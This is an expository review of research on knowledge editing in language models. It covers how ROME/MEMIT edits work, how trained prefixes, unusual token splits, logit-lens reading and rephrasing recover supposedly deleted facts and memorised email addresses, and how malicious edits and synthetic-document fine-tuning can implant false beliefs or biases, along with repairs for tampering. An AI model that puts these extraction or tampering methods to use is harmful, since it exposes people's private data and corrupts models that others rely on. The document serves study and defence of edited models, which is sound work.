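Mamba is a language model built without attention heads or MLPs. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied ROME to its 2.8-billion-parameter version, using 2,000 CounterFact facts. Each Mamba layer has three large matrices, and editing any one of them worked well in a range of early and middle layers. The best results came from editing the matrix that writes the layer's output into the residual stream, which is the closest equivalent of the one ROME edits in GPT-2. ROME edits can therefore work in a model without attention.

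Mamba still needs to move information between tokens. It uses a convolution followed by a state-space module, which carries a running summary of the text forward. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked this flow of information from the subject in layers 43 to 48, the right answer became less probable. Edits to two of the three matrices also began to generalise worse after about layer 43. This makes sense if an edit has to change the subject's vector before the model reads from it.

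So Mamba is a counterexample to the claim that ROME needs attention, but a transformer like GPT-2 could still rely on extra attention where Mamba does something else. Mamba might even have its own version of the effect, since its state-space module adjusts what it keeps according to the input. The result better fits the weaker claim that an edit changes the model's information about a subject at one position and that some later mechanism must carry the change to the answer.

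### How attention could deliver either answer

The over-attention results, in which late attention layers deliver the new answer, come from ordinary prompts. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, late attention heads brought back the original answer, but the prompts put text about that answer before the question. Heads that pass on whatever information is available could produce both results.

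Take one head and count support for the original answer as positive and support for the new one as negative. On the ordinary prompt, it gives the subject a weight of 0.5, and the edited subject's vector has a value of −8. The new answer leads by 4. Now put a description of Seattle in front. The head gives the word "Seattle" a weight of 0.4, leaving 0.2 for the subject, and the prefix has also weakened the edit there to −5. If "Seattle" has a value of 6, the total is

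$$0.4 \times 6 + 0.2 \times (-5) = 1.4$$

and the original answer leads. Neither the head nor the edited weights have changed. Here the head copies "Seattle" from the prompt, so the example doesn't settle whether the model still stores the fact.

Different heads might also produce the new answer on ordinary prompts and bring back the original answer after a prefix about it. Nobody has compared these heads directly, and the studies mostly analysed different models. Qwen2.5-7B would be a good place to start, since both groups edited a version of it. A researcher could edit a set of facts, find the heads that contribute most to the new answers on ordinary prompts, and then zero those heads on a second set of facts, with and without the prefix. If the same heads produce both answers, zeroing them should weaken the new answer on ordinary prompts and the original answer on prompts with the prefix.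 If different heads are responsible, it should weaken only the new answer.

When Xie and colleagues zeroed heads, the new answer gained only slightly, and the reason may be that those heads were carrying some of the new answer too.

The same experiment could show why the answer changes. The researcher would keep the prefix but stop the chosen heads from attending to it, letting them spread their attention over the remaining tokens. If the new answer returned, the prefix must have been supplying the original answer or drawing attention away from the subject. If the original answer were still more likely than the new one, the heads would be getting it from somewhere else. Earlier layers might have copied it from the prefix to later tokens, so the test would be most informative with a prefix that weakens the edit without naming or describing Seattle.

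## Recovering original answers by changing only the input

If a prompt mentions Seattle and an edited model answers "Seattle", the model may be recalling the original fact or copying the word from the prompt. Ruling out copying requires added text that restores the original answer without containing it. One way to get such text is to choose it using other facts. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained prefixes on one set of edited facts and tested them on another, without changing the edited weights. For 80.1% of the test facts, the model's top prediction was again what it had been before the edit.

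### One prefix for many facts

The MEMENTO method puts a prefix of 16 vectors in front of the question, and the model processes them like the vectors of ordinary tokens. Training adjusts only these vectors, which don't have to match any real tokens. In each experiment, the researchers trained a single prefix on 1,000 edited CounterFact facts and tested it on 1,000 others. In their illustration, an edit changes an athlete's position from quarterback to midfielder, and the prefix brings back "quarterback".

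The training objective has four parts. The first trains the prefix to make the original answer likely, and the second trains it to put that answer ahead of the new one by a set margin. The third discourages changes to the model's predictions on ten ordinary sentences. The fourth penalises any difference between the model's whole distribution over the next token and the unedited model's.

Baser and colleagues tested MEMIT, AlphaEdit and three methods related to MEMIT (RECT, PRUNE and CoME). RECT keeps only the 40% of weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights, PRUNE shrinks the strongest components of the update, and CoME also tries to remove the outdated knowledge. The table shows the percentage of test facts on which the edited model with the prefix made the unedited model's top prediction. The percentages are averages over the five methods.

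| Model | Prefix trained on the same editing method | Prefix trained on another method | Prefix of ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.6 | 76.4 | 52.4 |
| GPT-J | 79.2 | 78.4 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.4 | 80.8 | 46.2 |

On the same tests, the shared mask from *One Mask to Rule Them All* averaged 73.1%. The prefixes worked almost as well when the researchers moved them to a model edited with a different method. This is not very surprising, because all five methods compute keys and values as MEMIT does and change the same layers. A prefix trained on MEMIT edits might do much worse on a model edited by fine-tuning.

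The prefix doesn't need to be long. A single vector recovered the original answer for 54–58% of MEMIT edits, and two vectors recovered it for 70–73%. More vectors sometimes hurt, and with 64, recovery in Llama 3 fell to 58%. One vector seems unlikely to carry separate corrections for a thousand facts it was never trained on, so the prefix probably changes something the edits have in common.

For the text version, an automated search picked 16 ordinary tokens that made the original answers more likely on the training facts. These tokens recovered 49.0% of the original answers on average. This lower figure is a better guide to what a user could recover by typing, since trained vectors can put a model into internal states that no text produces.

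### What the prefix does to the edit

To see how the prefix works, Baser and colleagues measured the length of the vector that the MEMIT edit adds at the last subject position, $\|\Delta W k\|$, and summed it over the edited layers. The prefix reduced this total by 82% in GPT2-XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3.

The update $\Delta W$ is the same with and without the prefix, so the reduction must come from the key. For a single edit, it would mean that the prefix lowers the share $a(k)$ of the edit that the key receives. The prefix can reach the key through the attention layers below the edited MLPs. When an attention head at the subject divides its attention between the prefix and the original text, its output becomes

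$$(1 - \alpha)\,o + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha = \sum_j \alpha_j$$

where $o$ is what the head would have written without the prefix, $v_j$ is what it reads from prefix vector $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the attention that vector gets. The prefix therefore dilutes the old output and adds something of its own. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) uses a similar decomposition, and reports that trained prefixes can also change the pattern of attention considerably, although many researchers had thought they could only add a bias to the output.

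A prefix could shrink the edit's write by making the key match the edited keys less well, or just by reducing the key's norm. A smaller norm would also shrink the original matrix's output $Wk$, so comparing the two reductions would show whether the prefix weakens the edit in particular.

Baser and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the original answer's probability across layers. Without the prefix, this probability fell in the later layers of the edited models, especially in GPT-J and Llama 3. With the prefix, it rose at about the same depth as in the unedited model and ended up even higher. The higher final probability suggests that the prefix does more than cancel the edit.

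Finally, they compared the hidden states of the edited and unedited models. At the last position in the final layer, the cosine similarity was 0.80 in GPT2-XL, 0.68 in GPT-J and 0.66 in Llama 3. When both models received the same prefix, the similarity rose to 0.993, 0.991 and 0.987. Giving both models the prefix is the right comparison, because a prefix given to only one would account for much of the difference.

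I would not count this as independent evidence, though. The two models differ only in the edited matrices, so if the update writes almost nothing, their hidden states must be similar. They would also be similar if the prefix made both models ignore the subject, although in that case the edited model wouldn't recover the original answers.

### A weakened edit or an outvoted one

These measurements suggest that MEMENTO weakens the edit at its source. The prefix changes the key, so the update adds little and the model recalls the fact roughly as it did before the edit. This explanation differs from the ones based on attention. In the over-attention account, the edited matrix writes a strong signal and later attention layers pass it on. A prompt could overcome that signal if late heads added enough support for "Seattle", but the edit itself would stay fully active.

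The edit write fell about as much for facts that the prefix failed to recover as for those it recovered, so a weaker write can't be the whole explanation, though it could still be necessary. Suppose that normal recall gives "Seattle" a lead of 6 and the edit subtracts 11, so that "Paris" leads by 5. A prefix that weakens the edit by 82% reduces that 11 to about 2. "Seattle" then leads by 4 if recall still contributes 6, but "Paris" leads by 1 if the prefix has also disturbed recall so that it contributes only 1.

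Baser and colleagues say that their analyses don't establish a causal mechanism. To test whether the prefix recovers the original answer by weakening the edit, a researcher could restore the edit to full strength. They would run the edited model on the plain question and record the vector that the update adds at every question token in each edited layer, then run the model with the prefix and substitute the recorded vectors for the weakened ones. If the model went back to the edited answer, "Paris", recovery must have depended on weakening the edit. If it still answered "Seattle", something in the later layers would be overriding the edit even at full strength.

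It would also help to do the reverse and scale down the write on the plain question, for example by 82% in GPT2-XL. This would show whether a partial reduction of that size is enough to recover the original answer, since removing the write completely at every token would restore the unedited model by definition. Baser and colleagues report neither test.

### How much of the effect is specific to edits

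The prefix also affects unedited models. Baser and colleagues put the prefixes they had trained on edited models in front of factual prompts to the unedited ones, and scored the continuations in two ways. For the first score, another language model judged whether the continuation, of up to 32 tokens, expressed the right answer anywhere. The second was stricter and counted only continuations that began with the answer. The results are percentages averaged over the prefixes from the five editing methods.

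| Model | Answer expressed: no prefix | Prefix | Answer comes first: no prefix | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 21.7 | 35.2 | 14.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-J | 33.0 | 57.6 | 19.5 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 72.6 | 29.1 | 65.3 |
| Average | 35.8 | 55.1 | 21.1 | 50.9 |

Part of the prefix's effect is therefore general. Some of it is probably due to format, since training rewarded the prefix for making the answer come immediately after the prompt, and the stricter score rose much more than the lenient one. But the lenient score still rose by 19 percentage points, so the models also gave right answers that they otherwise wouldn't have given within 32 tokens.

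These figures are hard to reconcile with the recovery rates. Unedited GPT-J began with the right answer 57.5% of the time with the prefix from MEMIT edits and 19.5% without it, so the prefix must have changed how the continuation began on at least 38% of prompts. If the prefix affects the edited model in nearly the same way, as the hidden states suggest, the edited model with the prefix should agree with the unedited model without it on at most about 62% of prompts, but the reported agreement for those edits is 80%. The recall test may have used different facts, or the recovery test may have given the prefix to the unedited model as well. In the second case, the 80% would show that the edit makes little difference when the prefix is present, but not that the model had returned to its ordinary behaviour.

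Models often fail to produce facts they have stored, so it is unsurprising that a prefix can improve recall in an unedited model. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this failure occurs in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the answer after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step thinking they failed to recall 26–34%.

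The gap between encoding and recall was larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those. It had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and directly recalled 63.3% of those. When models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were allowed to think before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues used a model's behaviour to judge whether it had encoded a fact. A passage of about 100 words can help a model guess, although they tried to exclude guessable answers.

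Their results are also relevant to reversed questions, on which edited models do very badly. Most of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed, but in multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of them and easier for nine. So a model that can't answer a reversed question may still hold some association between the two names.

This makes recovery in edited models harder to interpret. If ordinary models hold many facts that a plain question doesn't bring out, an edited model's failure to answer "Seattle" is weak evidence that the fact is gone. But a prefix that improves recall in general could bring back "Seattle" without acting on the edit, though it might just as well strengthen "Paris", the edited answer. One could test this by training a prefix only to improve recall in the unedited model and then using it on the edited one. A random prefix would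 be another useful control, since any unusual text before the subject may weaken the match with the edited key. Baser and colleagues report neither control.

The prefix may also have learned to guess. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* showed that prompts trained on one set of facts can help predict others even if the model doesn't store them. On a standard set of facts, always giving the most common answer for each relation was right 17.3% of the time. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name reached 24.6%. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. Trained prompts also produced some correct answers from a copy of BERT with random weights. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) likewise found that trained vectors can steer untrained networks, though not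 towards every target.

An 80% recovery rate seems much too high for guessing alone, but the two studies used different facts and scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest a better check that sets aside the facts a simple guesser gets right. If a prefix still recovered most of the remaining answers, those answers would have to come from the model.

The training also uses information from before the edit, which could give away the original answers, but recovery of MEMIT edits changed little when Baser and colleagues dropped the comparison with the unedited model's predictions. It went from 79.0% to 80.0% in GPT2-XL, from 80.0% to 75.5% in GPT-J, and from 84.0% to 82.5% in Llama 3. Dropping the comparison had a larger effect on ordinary text. The full objective multiplied perplexity on other text by 1.74, 1.97 and 1.07 in the three models, and without the comparison the factors were 7.31, 3.50 and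 1.60. Training the prefix still requires the original answers to the training facts, but those don't give the answers to the test facts, except through the kind of regularity that Zhong and colleagues describe.

An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of how often recovery works when the model certainly still holds the original fact. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) changed models' answers without touching the weights, by putting false statements and examples before the question in the prompt. They then trained a few extra vectors, placed just before the question, to make the model disregard that text. The best results restored the original prediction in over 80% of cases, though GPT2-XL reached at most 78%. MEMENTO's rates on weight edits are about the same. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the similar rates are at least what we would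 expect if MEMIT-style edits left most of the original facts usable.

### The same question in different tokens

A smaller change to the input keeps the same characters and alters only how they are split into tokens. A tokenizer normally splits text in one fixed way, but the vocabulary usually allows many others. "Needle" might be one token, or it might be "Need" and "le". Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, found that models handled splits they had never seen in training surprisingly well, though performance declined as the splits became more unusual.

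In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits survive such changes. They used five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 families, six sets of facts, the five editing methods from the MEMENTO study, and one unlearning method. They kept only questions that the unedited model answered correctly with the normal split, and asked each one with 30 random alternative splits. On average, 38.6% of these splits brought back the original answer. The rate varied from about 20% to 59% across combinations of model, method and dataset, and averaged 34% for AlphaEdit and 43% for the unlearning method.

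Copying can't explain this, because the question doesn't contain the answer and the researchers added no text. They also didn't train anything on other facts, so there was no trained prefix that could have produced the answer by guessing.

The 38.6% needs a baseline, because an unusual split can make a model fail even before an edit. On questions about real authors, Llama 3 gave the original answer for 70.1% of the splits before a MEMIT edit and 43.8% afterwards, so the edit reduced original answers by less than two fifths. After the edit, the model gave the new answer for 29.7% of the splits and neither answer for 26.5%.

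A split can escape an edit without recovering the original fact. In one example, AlphaEdit had changed the model's answer for the author of *1984* from George Orwell to George R.R. Martin. One split brought back Orwell, but another made the model name Michael Moorcock. With the unlearning method, up to about 70% of splits on some datasets gave neither the original answer nor the replacement.

Still, the original answer tends to recur across splits, while the wrong answers vary. *The Tokens Remember* describes a search that selects among splits and takes the most frequent answer that differs from the edited one, without access to the original model. The search identified the original answer for 60.9% of facts on average, and for 74.5% the original was among the five most frequent candidates. With random splits, the figures were 30.7% and 36.9%. This recurrence would be hard to explain if the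 edited models had kept no link between these subjects and their original answers.

For the MEMIT edits in the author questions, the splits of a name that gave the original answer had subject vectors more similar to the normal split's, measured just above the edited layers, than the splits that gave the new answer. This doesn't fit well with the obvious explanation, which is that changing a name's tokens should change the key at its last token, so that the name receives a smaller share of the edit. If the edit acted more strongly on closer matches, we would expect the more similar splits to give the new answer.

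The measure may be misleading, because it compares whole vectors without whitening and probably reflects how well the model has recognised the subject. Measuring what the edit writes for each split would be a more direct test, but the study doesn't report it. The researchers say they chose the similarity score because it helps find the original answers, and don't offer it as a theory of where models store facts.

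They also tried to close these routes in Llama 3 by repeatedly finding a split that brought back the original answer and applying MEMIT to it. After four rounds, the share of splits that returned the original answer fell from 32% to 4%, but the unwanted changes to closely related facts were 8.6 times as large. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share to 8%, with 5.2 times the side effects of a single MEMIT edit.

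## Editing as a means of removing private or dangerous knowledge

How much it matters that a model still holds the original fact depends on the purpose of the edit. If a developer edits a model because a country has a new president, keeping the old president's name does little harm as long as ordinary questions get the new name, and it even helps with questions about the past. But if the purpose is to delete someone's home address, the edit fails when anyone can get the address out of the model by any method.

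When an edit is meant to delete a fact, it matters less whether the model still uses the fact or a researcher can only decode it. An attacker who reads a phone number from a hidden state has obtained it, even if nothing later in the network depends on that state. Prompts that name the original answer also matter less, because anyone who can write one already knows the secret or has guessed it, and can at most get the model to confirm it.

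### When a fact counts as deleted

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, proposed a standard for deletion and were the first to test ROME and MEMIT edits against it. The attacker extracts a set of $B$ candidate answers from the edited model, and the attack succeeds if the original answer is one of them. For $N$ facts with original answers $y_i$ and candidate sets $C_i$, the success rate is

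$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i \in C_i], \qquad |C_i| = B$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

They allow several guesses because an attacker can often check them one by one, as with a password. An attacker might also act on all of them at once, for example by harassing someone at ten possible email addresses. A person who has asked a company to delete their work address would hardly be satisfied if it still appeared in every list of 20 guesses.

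A list of 20 candidate answers reveals more for some facts than for others. An attacker without the model could often get someone's native language in 20 guesses, but almost never their phone number. CounterFact has many facts that are as easy to guess as a native language, so success rates on it should be compared with what an attacker could guess without the model, not with zero.

### Reading hidden states and rephrasing the question

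Patil and colleagues tested GPT-J on 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from ZsRE. Before the edits, GPT-J answered correctly on all of these facts, and each answer was a single token. The main experiment used ROME to delete one fact at a time by making the model answer "dummy".

Two of the attacks apply the logit lens to the edited model's hidden states. One collects the top-ranked words from several layers. The other collects the words whose probability rises or falls most between neighbouring layers, since a suppressed answer may appear in the middle of the network and then disappear. A third attack needs no access to the model's internals: another language model rephrases the question, and the attacker samples the edited model's answers to each version.

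With 20 candidates, the better of the two hidden-state attacks recovered 38% of the CounterFact answers, and rephrasing recovered 29%. A single candidate was enough in 18% of cases. Recovery rates varied a lot depending on what the edit trained the model to do. The table gives the percentage of original answers recovered with 20 candidates.

| Method | Aim of the edit | Top words in each layer | Changes between layers | Rephrasing |
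|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Give a false answer | 99.2 | 99.8 | 20.1 |
| ROME | Answer "dummy" | 36.8 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| ROME | Make the original unlikely | 22.2 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| ROME | Flatten the logit lens | 1.7 | 2.4 | 27.9 |
| MEMIT | Give a false answer | 98.6 | 98.8 | 36.4 |
| MEMIT | Answer "dummy" | 67.1 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| MEMIT | Make the original unlikely | 39.2 | 46.2 | 34.1 |
| MEMIT | Flatten the logit lens | 34.2 | 39.0 | 50.8 |

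After ordinary edits, such as replacing "Seattle" with "Paris", the original answer was still among the candidates almost every time. This may not mean that the fact survived, because an edit that promotes "Paris" in the middle layers probably also promotes other cities, which have similar output vectors. If "Chicago" turned up among the candidates as often as "Seattle", the attack would be finding cities in general. On ZsRE, reading the top words after the same kind of ROME edit recovered only 21% of the answers.

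The last row for each method shows Patil and colleagues' defence, an edit that makes the logit lens's distribution as even as possible in the intermediate layers as well as at the output. With ROME, this cut the success rate of the second hidden-state attack from 38% to 2.4% without doing more damage to the model's other knowledge. It hardly affected the rephrasing attack, which still succeeded 28% of the time. The defence was much weaker with MEMIT.

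Adding rephrased questions to the edit protected only against those rephrasings, not new ones. More aggressive edits made the rephrasing attack less successful, but they also changed accuracy on neighbouring facts by about 28 percentage points.

Exposing even 2.4% of real secrets could be too much. Later attacks are also stronger. Baser and colleagues trained prefixes that recover most of the original predictions without reading any hidden states, although training them requires more access than typing a question does.

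### Removing memorised email addresses

Personal data differs from most CounterFact facts because a model may have memorised the passage around it word for word. GPT-J's training data includes a large collection of emails from the energy company Enron. When researchers gave the model the 200 tokens before an address in that collection, it completed 537 addresses correctly. When they asked for a named person's address instead, it answered correctly at most 68 times.

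*Enhancing Data Privacy in Large Language Models through Private Association Editing* (Venditti, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2026) introduced PAE, an adaptation of MEMIT intended to break the link between the person and the address. PAE edits short prompts such as "The mail address of John Smith is" so that the model gives a dummy address. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) edited the memorised passage itself. The table shows how many real addresses GPT-J still produced when the attacker supplied 50, 100 or 200 tokens of the original text.

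| Method | Prompt used for the edit | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 353 | 476 | 537 |
| MEMIT | Sentence about the person | 203 | 301 | 368 |
| PAE | Sentence about the person | 173 | 256 | 325 |
| MEMIT | Memorised passage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PME | Memorised passage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GRACE | Memorised passage | 313 | 386 | 7 |

After editing with PAE, the model still leaked 325 of 537 addresses (60.5%) when given the longest prompts. Venditti and colleagues mistakenly report that percentage as the share protected.

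The two MEMIT rows are the most informative because they share the same model, attack and basic editing method, yet one set of edits left 368 addresses exposed and the other left none. The studies may have used different settings, but the formula for the share $a(k)$ would predict a gap like this. The text before the person's name is different in a short sentence than in a long email, so the keys at the name are different too, and an edit made for the short sentence may hardly affect the email.

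Ruzzetti and colleagues' method, PME, changes the MLPs in every layer. It first finds a final-layer vector that makes the dummy address likely. It then divides the change among the layers according to how closely the MLP outputs accumulated up to each layer already point towards that vector. This avoids having to guess which MLPs hold the address, but it leaves the attention weights unchanged. When PME removed email addresses, phone numbers and URLs from GPT-J together, 5 leaks remained, compared with 20 for MEMIT. The paper gives the total before editing as 2,655, but its separate counts add up to 2,179.

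These results are impressive, but the attacks are weaker than those of Patil and colleagues. The attacker prompted the model with the edited passages or the last part of them, and saw only its most likely answer to each prompt. The attacker didn't read the hidden states, reword the passages or try to undo the edit. Narrow tests can be misleading. GRACE, which stores its corrections in an added component instead of the weights, blocked nearly all leaks when the prompt was the exact passage it had edited, but failed when the attacker left out the first half. PME passed that test, but we don't know how it would do on harder ones. Ruzzetti and colleagues say that attacks with repeated queries need more study, and that editing can't deal with secrets that are private only because of their context.

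Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2025), in *REVS*, changed a small set of neurons for each piece of sensitive information. They report that their method resisted extraction attacks better than other methods.

At least one developer has taken up weight editing for privacy. Almawave, the Italian company that makes the Velvet models, reports in *PME and PAE* (2025) that it has tested PME on versions with 2 and 14 billion parameters for its customers. Xompero, Ruzzetti and colleagues published results for the smaller version in *Protecting the Privacy in Velvet with Model Editing* (2025). With 100-token prompts, the number of leaked addresses fell from 341 to between 12 and 16, depending on the text used to estimate $C$. With 200-token prompts, it fell only from 31 to 16 or 17. The researchers suggest that the small number of addresses explains the weaker result, but fewer addresses should, if anything,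 be easier to remove. They also say that the 14-billion-parameter version needs more investigation.

Almawave doesn't rely on editing alone. It also tried to remove personal information from Velvet's training data. All these models are small. Ruzzetti and colleagues tested models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters, far fewer than in the models whose dangerous knowledge people worry about most.

### Editing the layers that look facts up

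If an edit fails because it leaves the fact in other layers, editing the layers that hold the fact should work better. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, using Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They changed facts by fine-tuning different parts of each model instead of using ROME, usually training about the same number of parameters, and compared the results.

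One choice of components to edit was those that causal tracing picks out. Another was the MLPs that look up the fact, which add it to the subject's vector for later components to extract. For a dataset of athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football, Guo and colleagues found these MLPs with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the athlete's sport from the model's vectors. They chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so for that dataset they chose the MLPs that contributed most to the answer through the components that extract it.

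When researchers edited models to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, edits to the lookup MLPs carried over to multiple-choice questions better than the other edits did, by more than 40 percentage points. Probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly after edits to the components found by causal tracing, and did worst after edits to the lookup MLPs.

Guo and colleagues also tested relearning, which is a realistic attack on any model whose weights are public. They split the edited athletes into two halves, retrained the model on the true sports of one half, and tested it on the other. Knowing one athlete's sport is almost no help in predicting another's, so if the second half also improves, the model probably still had the information. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits based on causal tracing and about 20% after edits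 to the lookup MLPs. If these are plain accuracies, 20% is lower than random guessing among the three sports would give, so it is not evidence that the original facts survived.

This part of the evidence comes from a single task. On CounterFact, retraining brought back almost nothing no matter which components had been trained, so those results can't be used to compare the components.

The study is consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that knowing where a fact is stored doesn't help in choosing where to edit. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit succeeds, while Guo and colleagues measured how well it holds up afterwards, and both found causal tracing to be a poor guide. The lookup MLPs may overlap with the ones ROME changes, so the result doesn't show that ROME edits the wrong layers.

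Xie and colleagues found late attention heads that still weakly promoted the answers their models had been trained to withhold. Training a model to forget is therefore not necessarily a safe alternative to editing, even though it can change more of the weights.

### Making a correction stick

When an edit is meant to correct a fact, the new answer has to hold up in many situations. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured this mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in the deletion studies. The researchers implanted 24 false facts, some of them plausible recent events and others as absurd as an inverse cube law of gravity.

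AlphaEdit has been compared with two other methods. One puts a persuasive description of a false fact in the prompt. The other, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on 40,000 generated texts, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had fully learned this should also use it when writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much bakeries spend on maintenance. AlphaEdit did badly on such tasks. Models trained on the documents usually applied the new fact, and for most facts they kept giving it when told that their training had been false, or when another model argued against it for four turns. The absurd facts were less robust. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called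 it false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which is built for single facts. Slocum and colleagues described each false fact in several paragraphs, which they had to split into one-sentence edits for AlphaEdit. Still, a developer who wants to correct something with many consequences would do better to train the model on documents.

A deeply implanted fact can coexist with the original one. After Qwen3 32B was trained on the cake documents, it noted in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice and then recommended 450°F. The correction succeeded, but if 350°F had been a secret, the model would have leaked it.

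The model's internal vectors don't show that the original fact is gone either. After document training, a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones usually classified the original fact as false. But it did the same when the false fact was only in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights.

### Leaving material out of the training data

Removing sensitive material before training avoids the weaknesses of editing, because a model that was never trained on a secret has no original answer to recover. Patil and colleagues still prefer editing, because finding all the sensitive text is difficult and checking that its removal worked requires expensive retraining. Removing text before training also can't help someone who asks a company to delete their data from a finished model.

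Removal before training is more attractive for dangerous knowledge, because developers can identify it in advance. But a capable model could probably piece together a skill such as hacking from ordinary knowledge of programming and networks. It can't work out a phone number from other facts, so removing every copy of a number from the training data should be much more effective than removing texts about hacking.

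The editing experiments targeted small pieces of information, which limits what we can learn from them about removing dangerous knowledge. Patil and colleagues deleted one-token answers, and Guo and colleagues changed single attributes of athletes. Instructions for making a weapon involve many facts and the ability to combine them, so an edit to one subject and relation wouldn't remove that knowledge.

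### Finding and repairing malicious edits

If edits leave the original facts recoverable, anyone who has downloaded a tampered model may be able to repair it. Youssef and colleagues cite earlier findings that a single malicious edit can bias a model or make it give unethical answers. Deleting the strongest components of the edited matrix often undoes such edits. The possible repairs require different kinds of access to the model.

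| Repair | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Restore the original weights | A trusted copy of the original model |
| Identify the edited subject from the weight change | The matrix before and after the edit |
| Read the new answer from the edited matrix | The model's weights and hundreds of practice edits |
| Delete the strongest components | The edited weights |
| Reverse only chosen edits | The edited weights and prompts about the suspected facts |
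| Apply a shared mask | The edited weights and practice edits with known original answers |
| Add a trained prefix | The ability to input vectors, and original answers to other edited facts |
| Split the question into unusual tokens | Control over how the input is split |

The first option is best when it is available. The others matter mainly when someone gets a model from a third party and can't check it against the original.

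Deleting components requires the fewest assumptions of any method that changes the weights. Youssef and colleagues report that the same decomposition can also help find which matrices were edited. Reading the new answer from the matrix requires more. For kinds of fact absent from training, its accuracy on ROME edits was at least 87% in all four models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. But the practice edits used for training started from the unedited model, and a defender without a copy of it would have to make them on the suspect model instead.

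A defender who has both versions of the matrix can learn which subject was edited, and the ROME formula shows how. Subtracting one version from the other leaves $r q^T$, where $q$ is proportional to $C^{-1}k_*$. Multiplying by $C$ gives

$$Cq = \frac{k_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

which points in the same direction as the edited key. The defender can estimate $C$ from ordinary text, run the model on a list of names, and look for the name whose key matches.

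An attacker can do the same thing. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that weight updates can leak the data they were meant to erase. If a company releases a model and later publishes a version with someone's details edited out, comparing the two can reveal whose details they were, and the first version still contains them. The paper proposes a defence that disguises the subject's trace in the update. It also suggests that regulators could use the attack to check that an update makes only the changes its developer claims. The two proposals partly conflict, because a disguise that protects a private person would presumably also help someone hide a malicious edit.

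Someone tampering with a model also doesn't have to use ROME. Training on synthetic documents would probably be harder to trace and reverse, since it spreads the change over much more of the model. Slocum and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B by looking for any linear probe that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The test caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The repairs in the table therefore offer the most protection against simple edits, which a careful attacker has little reason to use.
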